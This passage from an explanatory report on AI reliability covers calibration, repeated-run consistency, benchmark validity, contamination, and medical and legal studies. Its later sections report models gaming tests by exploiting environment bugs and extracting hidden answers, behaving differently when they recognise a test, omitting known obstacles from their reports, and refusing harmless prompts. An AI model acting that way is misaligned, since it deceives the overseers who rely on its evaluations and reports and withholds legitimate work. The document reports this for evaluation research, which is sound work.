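| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| Second on the leaderboard | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| First on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |

Calibration errors have fallen considerably since the launch, but part of the drop comes from higher accuracy alone, because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. The top-ranked model's calibration error is 39%, only a little lower than it would be if the model claimed complete certainty in every answer. The second-ranked model answers fewer questions correctly, but its confidence is much closer to its accuracy.

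The exam also makes models look more overconfident than they would in ordinary use, because its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The filter removes the questions it got right and keeps the 20% it got wrong, so on the remaining questions the model is 80% confident and always wrong. The makers didn't filter the questions against newer models, but those models may fail many of the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly replicated the finding.

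### Predicting success before and during a task

For longer jobs, it is more useful to know in advance whether the model will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, which showed a trend of improvement.

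In a second experiment, models received nine job offers in a row. Each job paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and the researchers picked the jobs so that a model could do about half of them. Accepting or declining every offer would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. The models' decisions made sense given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs.

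Some models became more selective after failing. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the jobs, and its profits rose even though its AUROC had not improved. Declining jobs at random would have earned nothing, so the profit must have come from using a ranking that the model could already produce. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many jobs as before and roughly broke even. In a study described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people lowered their estimates after doing badly on a task, while chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident.

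Working on a task didn't reliably improve the estimates either. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 500 software repairs and asked for a new estimate of their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, clearly got better at telling successes from failures between the start and the end. Reasoning models had no advantage. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the trend among the Claude models suggests that later models could be better.

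### When the model changes

A confidence method that worked on one version of a model may not work on the next. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using snapshots saved while training three open models. Between two snapshots, a model gains some facts and loses others. The team collected questions that only one of the two snapshots answered correctly. On these questions, a good method should report higher confidence for the snapshot that is right.

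One control experiment shows how misleading an ordinary test of confidence can be. Researchers attached the confidence figures from an early snapshot of a model to the answers of later snapshots, without examining the later snapshots. On a set of trivia questions, these old figures still had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, because obscure questions mostly stay difficult. On the questions where the model had changed, their AUROC was exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

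Confidence based on the current model's own answer probabilities, with the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing added together, did better. For one 8-billion-parameter model on quiz questions from *Jeopardy!*, it had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set and 0.760 on the changed questions. An add-on trained on graded answers from the later snapshots scored about the same on the full set (0.890) but higher on the changed questions (0.825).

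The add-on's advantage came from newly graded answers, and it largely disappeared when the questions changed from trivia to biomedicine. Using a separate model as a judge didn't solve the problem either, because it worked while the judge could answer the questions itself but fell behind as the models it judged became more capable. All of these were base models partway through training, and a commercial update usually changes the post-training as well. A hospital that relies on a confidence score would therefore have to grade answers to a new batch of its own medical questions after each update.

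### What readers infer

Most replies don't state the model's confidence as a percentage, so readers judge it from the tone and the amount of detail. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People who saw the model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. The model's internal confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

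Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. Part of the problem is therefore communication, which a developer could improve without making the model more knowledgeable. But the wording can only be as reliable as the internal confidence it reflects, which post-training often makes less reliable. Readers can also misread verbal labels. To score their models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had to decide that "somewhat high" meant 0.67 and "high" meant 0.83, but a patient who reads "high confidence" in a chat window doesn't see those numbers.

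### Answering only above a threshold

An organisation can let a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, and pass the other questions to a person. This is called selective answering, and the share of questions the model still answers is its coverage. In the example of 1,000 questions, a threshold between 60% and 90% cuts coverage from 100% to 60% and raises accuracy from 68% to 80%. The 400 questions passed to a person include 200 that the model would have got wrong and 200 that it would have got right. If the AUROC were closer to 1, the same gain in accuracy would require a much smaller cut in coverage. If the model always reported 68% confidence, a threshold could only make it answer everything or nothing.

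Calibration matters when deciding where to put the threshold. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses six, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 6/7, or about 86%. Answers given with 90% confidence meet that threshold. If the 90% were accurate, they would earn 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 points each on average. But only 80% of them are right, so they lose an average of 0.4 points each. If the confidence figures were corrected to 80% and 50%, the model would give no answers and score zero, which is better than losing points.

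Confidence ratings can be accurate on average but much too high for some kinds of answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) looked at computer-security answers from Qwen3-8B that a predictor had rated 70% to 80% likely to be right. The average rating was 76%, and 75% of the answers were right. But where the model considered several plausible answers in its chain of thought, only 50% were right, versus 91% of the rest. A 70% threshold would accept both groups. Correcting the ratings separately for groups like these lowered the Brier score, a measure of prediction error, by 4.5% to 15% across four datasets, compared with correcting by topic alone. The method requires access to the chain of thought, which not every service provides.

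A single confidence score for a long answer can't show which of its sentences are wrong. Abbasli and colleagues split each answer into claims and score each claim, so that a person can check only the doubtful ones. Their method failed on questions with false premises, where a model such as GPT-4o can produce fluent, high-confidence claims that are wrong. Repeated sampling offers little protection, because the model may accept the premise every time. If someone asks how to treat a disease that doesn't exist, the model may recommend the same treatment in every sample, and its answer will pass any confidence threshold.

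## Does a model that can do a task do it every time?

A model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, though some wrong answers recur on every run. A benchmark score averages over such runs, so it doesn't show how much a result depends on chance.

### Once in several tries, or every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are correct. If a model does a task n times and gets it right c times, researchers estimate them as

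pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

Suppose five runs out of six are correct. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs. With only one wrong run to go round, every pick contains a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. Ten of the picks include the wrong run and five don't, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. (Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but with so few runs that shortcut comes out too high on average.)

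| Correct runs out of 6 | Accuracy (pass@1) | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

A model that fails one time in ten will get six out of six more than half the time, so even the top row doesn't prove that a model is reliable.

pass@k suits a programmer who can run tests on four attempts and keep the one that works. pass^k suits anyone who has to use whatever answer comes up.

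Models with the same accuracy can differ in both pass@k and pass^k. If a model solves the same 80% of tasks on every run and never solves the rest, its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80%. If it instead has an 80% chance of solving each task on each run, its pass@4 is 99.8% and its pass^4 is 41%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures variation between runs separately from differences between tasks. Most models show both. In the tenants' advice office, accuracy on the typed letters was 92%, pass@5 was 100% and pass^5 was 80%.

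*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports results for a model with 32 billion parameters on retail tasks from the agent benchmark τ²-bench. The model succeeded on 81.6% of single runs, but it completed only 56.1% of tasks on all four runs. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, the second figure would have been about 44%.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models repeatedly succeed at tasks that most people find easy. Their benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Other prompts involve reordering text, following a formatting rule or noticing a false premise.

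Each of the 136 prompt families has an original and three close variants, which change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but keep the same kind of problem. The team ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without search or other tools. They calculated pass^4 for each prompt and multiplied the four results in a family to get the chance that all 16 runs are right. The table shows some of the models at the highest reasoning effort tested. The last column is the first column of scores raised to the 16th power.

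| Model | One run | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
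| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 1% |

Small differences between models on single runs become large over 16 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points in the first column of scores and by 29.4 points on whole families.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly across prompts, it would have completed only about 70% of the families without a mistake. It completed 92.4% because its errors cluster on particular prompts. Its first three scores are almost equal, so it nearly always passes a given prompt or nearly always fails it. About a dozen of the 544 prompts account for most of its failures.

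A model that fails one prompt is only slightly more likely to fail the other three in its family, although all four pose the same kind of problem. Across the 12 leading models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one prompt. A tester who sees a model pass one version of a question six times has therefore learned little about how it will do on the other versions.

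Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because every model has a close to 100% chance of being right at least once in 16 runs on a family of four prompts, each run four times. This is a generous test of ability, since a model passes even if it solves three of the prompts and fails the fourth every time. On any single prompt, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of succeeding at least once in four runs is only 0.4 percentage points higher than its chance of succeeding in all four, so its remaining failures look more like small gaps in its ability than inconsistency. Weaker models are less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from prompts that a model failed on every run and half from prompts that it passed only sometimes.

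Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same prompts. In one set of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of its 108 runs were wrong. The other three prompts together had 11 wrong runs out of 324. Checking one model's answer against another company's model is therefore less reliable than it seems.

Four people tried each family's original prompt with pen and paper. They were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. Most of the leading models did better than that on single runs. The comparison is uneven, though, because the team kept only families whose original prompt at least three of the four people solved, which raises the human score. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them to repeat a prompt, so there is no human figure for 16 successes in a row.

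As with Humanity's Last Exam, the way the team chose prompts tends to lower the models' scores. It kept a prompt only if at least one of several earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four tries. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, although 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the team finished collecting prompts.

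### Errors in reading images, and the effect of reasoning

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, classified the errors, but Gemini 4 Carbon labelled the same failures and got 72%. On the original prompts, including those the team later dropped, people by contrast did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). The models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks.

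In more than half of the counting errors, the model was off by one or got a single element wrong. Errors like this are hard to catch in a scanned form or a photographed letter, because a count of 11 instead of 12 looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't recount.

More reasoning made some models much more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four runs at both low effort and the highest setting. But from low effort to the highest setting, its chance of getting all four runs right rose from 90.7% to 97.5%, and its score on whole families rose from 74.3% to 92.4%.

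The gain was mostly in text and symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon went from 55.1% to 97.5% on families of mathematical and rule-following tasks when the team raised its reasoning effort from low to high, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Some models gained nothing. Gemini 4 Neon wrote about 12 times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest and scored one point less, a difference well within the margin of error. A buyer who tests a model at high effort and then runs it at low effort to save money may find it much less reliable.

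### Agents that work in many steps

Each of these prompts takes a single reply. Rabanser and colleagues examined longer jobs, using GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Their four dimensions of reliability break down into twelve metrics:

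| Dimension | What the metrics record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How far the outcome, the types of action, the order of actions and the cost vary over five runs of a task |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do |

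The 15 models date from early 2024 to mid-2026. Over that period, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score, which excludes safety, rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Among the score's components, calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where agents got better at estimating their average success rate but not at predicting which tasks they would fail.

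Agents remained inconsistent, often failing on some runs of a task they could solve. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Many handled tool timeouts well but did worse when the user reworded the request. Rewording caused pronounced drops in performance for several models on GAIA, where a small misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search.

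The newest models broke fewer rules. When agents broke a rule on τ-bench, they most often charged or refunded the wrong amount. Rabanser's team left safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average.

Their results may even overstate how consistent models are. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero for every model that allowed it. The remaining variation comes from sources such as tiny rounding differences on the servers. Products that use a higher temperature may be less consistent.

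### Other wordings and other days

A test can change the prompt while keeping the effect of luck nearly constant. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that software can check, such as a minimum of 400 words for a blog post. Their version, IFEval++, adds nine variants of each prompt: three rewordings, three with an extra, compatible request, and three with a changed requirement or task. A model succeeds on a case only if it passes all ten versions.

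GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but passed all ten versions of only 78.4% of them, a relative drop of 18.3%. This was the smallest drop among 46 models, and the largest was 61.8%, for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to pass ten times instead of once. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, so rewording caused only part of its drop, and the extra requests and changed requirements caused much of it.

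The stricter test also changed the models' ranking. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters was 17th among the open models on the original prompts and seventh on IFEval++. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many prompts fail. Someone choosing a model from the published IFEval scores could not have foreseen either result.

A public chatbot's answers can also change over time. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asks leading models the same questions every day. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. The first results, in its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, cover ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. People, not another model, scored the answers.

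Many answers were reliable, and models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other faults were more consistent, with several chatbots presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere and some giving outdated information as current. With 22 questions, the study can show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

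### Does reliability come with capability?

A model that is always right is also always consistent, but reliability may still need separate attention because better models are not necessarily more reliable.

Much of the recent evidence suggests that more capable models are more consistent. On Humanity's First Exam, the chance of succeeding at least once in four runs exceeds the chance of succeeding in all four by 24.5 points for GPT-6 Luna, a small model, by 3.8 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and by 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. High accuracy alone doesn't explain GPT-6.2 Astra's small difference, which would be about 8.5 points if the model had the same 97.8% chance of success on every prompt. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, accuracy on single runs rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and the score on whole families rose from 49.7% to 73.7%.

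Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for agents in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, which tested how well models could find the causes of 90 failures in online services. Replacing GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol raised the share of cases that an agent solved in at least one of three runs by only 2 to 7 percentage points. But the share that it solved in some runs and not in others fell from about a third to 7% or 8%, so the stronger model was much more consistent.

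This link has two possible exceptions. Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-range model, scored higher on whole families than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to answer some harmless prompts. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the differences may be due to chance.

Rabanser and colleagues found a more serious exception, which is that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, even though the larger ones were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer. The team suggests that a larger model varies more from run to run because it has more ways to solve a task.

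Part of this exception comes from how they define consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, their score for the task is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

which is 1 when the agent always succeeds and also when it always fails. Suppose a better model raises p from 0 to 0.8. Its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36, although its chance of five successes in a row rises from 0 to 33%. The definition makes sense for an engineer, who can put a guardrail around tasks that always fail. A customer who wants the right refund every time would still prefer the better model. The finding about small models is therefore weak evidence that capability harms reliability in the sense of correct results every time.

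In response to the general objection, Rabanser's team accepts that perfect accuracy would bring consistency, but points out that agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep moving to harder ones. Until then, one model may fail on the same tasks every time, which its users can learn to avoid, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time. This is a good reason to keep measuring reliability separately, even though newer results suggest that capability improves reliability more than the team's own data suggested. The newest models the team tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also well behind the current ones.

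A more capable model's remaining errors can be harder to catch by running it again. Users can find many of GPT-6 Luna's mistakes by running the same prompt several times and looking for answers that disagree. GPT-6.2 Astra makes far fewer mistakes, but when it gets a prompt wrong, it will rarely get it right on another run.

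## Do test results carry over to real use?

When the tenants' advice office tried typed test letters and then photographs of real ones, the share of correct dates fell from 92% to 70%. Most buyers have only a score from a benchmark that someone else designed and ran, and they have to judge how far it applies to their own work. The benchmark may not measure the ability it is named after. Its questions may have leaked, or its answer key may be wrong. The model may behave differently because it recognises a test, and someone may change the model afterwards. Studies of people using models avoid most of these problems, but they take so long that developers have usually replaced the models by the time the results appear.

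### What a benchmark score measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A typical question in a medical licensing exam describes a patient in one paragraph, includes every relevant finding and offers a few diagnoses to choose from. Patients in a clinic leave things out and mention things that don't matter. The exam still works for human candidates because nearly everyone who sits it has also spent years examining patients. A language model hasn't, so the same score is weaker evidence that it can do the rest of the job. Alaa and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that makers of medical benchmarks should put construct validity first.

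*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The reviewers found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark makers defined an ability, chose tasks for it and scored the answers. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests to compare models, so some published rankings may reflect chance differences.

Psychologists check construct validity partly by comparing tests. Two tests of the same ability should rank people similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. If two tests of legal reasoning rank the same ten models very differently, at least one test is measuring something else, unless the differences are noise. If a legal reasoning test ranks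 the models exactly as a trivia quiz does, its scores may mostly reflect how many facts each model has stored.

Test results are likely to carry over least well to work with many parts. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that tests of AI in coding, research and health care still largely follow the logic of older language-processing tests, and that a higher score therefore doesn't reliably mean a system is better at the work.

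Models sometimes pass a test without using the ability it is meant to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks before its release. In some tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out, and in one it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected this kind of cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. For example, a model that solves 50 of 100 tasks within the rules, cheats on 20 and fails 30 would score 70% if the cheats count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 62.5% if the testers drop those 20 tasks.

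### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which passes only if it satisfies tests the model can't see. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark to remove bad ones.

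OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reject correct fixes | 35.5% | The tests require a function with a particular name, which the task never mentions |
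| The tests check for things the task didn't ask for | 18.8% | The tests cover three bugs, but the description covers one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the audited tasks, which were ones that o3 struggled with. Across the whole benchmark, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were extremely hard or impossible to pass on merit. A model that solved every other task would have scored 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

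Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly mention. The model's chain of thought included the parameter's name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, which the model had evidently learned from the project's release notes. To find out how common such contamination was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, over 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Given little more than one task's ID, Gemini reproduced the task's description and fix, including the line numbers.

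Bad tests reject some correct fixes, which lowers a model's score. Leaked answers raise the score of a model that has memorised them, and can also help it pass the bad tests because they often contain the details those tests require. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training. The evidence for exposure is strong, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from it.

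Other benchmarks have faults too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page rates that test "Flawed", and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list Epoch AI's verdicts on eight more: one "Verified", three "Flawed" and four with too little information to judge. The matching public and private scores on AA-Omniscience suggest that contamination doesn't distort every test. It is a clear risk for exams in medicine and law, because past questions and answers circulate widely online. A buyer can avoid the problem by writing new questions, as the advice office did.

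### When a model recognises a test

Contamination mainly affects tests of what a model can do. Tests of how it behaves, such as whether it cheats or conceals a mistake, can also be unreliable because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was in a test and in one case told the researchers so. Researchers at OpenAI write that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

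According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the system card for OpenAI's November models reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. The AI news publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra had already shown so many that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it observed substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Testers look for recognition in the chain of thought, where a model may write that a scenario looks artificial. GPT-6 Astra wrote such remarks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had. The true rate of recognition may be even higher, since GPT-6 Astra generally puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed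 failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

It is harder to say how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to cheat. Some runs added a line at the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

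peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used the one prompt change that had looked most telling in earlier experiments. Being told about a test also differs from working it out. But Fable 5.2 cheated on a flawed programming task from an ordinary benchmark, even though it almost never cheated in most of peralice's honeypots. Its good record there may therefore partly reflect an ability to spot honeypots.

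A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters more when a hospital is checking whether it will report a missing blood test than when the hospital is checking whether it can identify a dangerous drug combination. Recognition could still affect the drug test if the model has some reason to underperform. In OpenAI's own tests, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, but those rates may differ in daily use.

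### Changes made after testing

Companies that build on a language model often change its tone, for example to make a health assistant sound kinder, and may assume that its accuracy stays the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested that assumption in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the model replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion.

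The team compared the warm models with the originals on medical exam questions, trivia, popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA, and prompts about conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest increase on medical questions (8.6 points) and the smallest on trivia (4.9 points). This was a substantial change, since the originals had been wrong on between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average effect on plain questions.

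The gap between the warm models and the originals widened when the questions were more like real conversations. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness and 11 points higher when the user suggested a wrong answer. Exam questions contain neither, but people who write to a health chatbot are often upset and often have a theory about what is wrong.

To check whether warmth was the cause, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were also shorter, but a difference in error rates of about 7 points remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

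Rerunning the usual benchmarks would have missed most of the rise in errors. Scores on MMLU and the maths test GSM8K hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. The team also told two of the models to be warm without fine-tuning them, using the standing instructions that a business writes for its chatbot. Errors rose in a similar way, though less and not as consistently.

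All five models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current products, and a developer who shapes a model's character throughout post-training may be able to avoid the trade-off. But a company that edits its chatbot's instructions after a successful test has not tested the version it is running.

### Medicine: the same model with patients and with clinicians

Bean also led a randomised study of how members of the public use chatbots for medical advice, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them written scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had prepared. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult one chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control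 group used their normal sources, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question, but the two results point to different faults. The models were already weak at choosing the right level of care, getting it wrong more than four times in ten when tested alone. They were very good at naming conditions, so the failure there arose in the conversation between the person and the model. Many users left out relevant details, so the model had less information than the full scenario contained. A relevant condition still came up in around two thirds of the conversations, but participants often didn't pick it out from the other possibilities.

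The researchers also had a language model play the patient, an inexpensive way to test a chatbot before release, but these simulations didn't predict the failures of human participants. The participants were also playing patients. They weren't ill, and someone in pain might have pressed the chatbot harder or panicked. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a higher exam score alone would hardly help, since the models could already name the condition 95% of the time.

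A study in Kenya gave a more favourable result with one of the same models. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom and colleagues from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o to check the clinician's entries in the electronic patient record during the visit, and raised an alert when it found a likely mistake. The clinician made the decision. In a sample of records reviewed by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

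These reductions are relative, and patients' reports of their recovery didn't differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI helped evaluate the tool, which was built on its own model. Still, the study took place in working clinics with real patients, so it was much closer to actual use than an exam.

Both studies used GPT-4o, so the model's medical knowledge can't explain the different results. In Nairobi, a trained person gathered the findings, the software read them directly from the record, and each alert referred to a specific entry. In the Oxford study, someone without medical training had to decide what to mention and then judge the reply. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies measured different outcomes, but it fits the Oxford transcripts. Neither study tested the models available in late 2026.

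### Law: research tools and court filings

Legal research tools look up real documents before they answer, which should prevent invented cases. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), using more than 200 legal questions, some of which contained false premises. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, which was less often than GPT-4 without such a tool but much more often than the sellers' advertising had suggested. No lawyers used the tools in these tests, so the rates measure only the products' errors.

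The figures describe the products as they were in 2024. Newer general models don't obviously do better on similar work, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with web search still failed on about a third of HalluHard's legal claims. But those results don't show whether the specialised tools have improved.

An invented legal case does harm when someone cites it in a court filing without reading it. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. By the end of 2025, it held more than 700 decisions from around the world.

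That number can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with a language model, courts don't catch every false citation, and the decisions often don't identify the model. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a judgment. The database is better evidence about whether people check a model's output than about the models themselves. In each case, a model invented something and a person submitted it without looking it up, and this continued for years after *Mata* made the risk widely known.

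### Office and research work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. People graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

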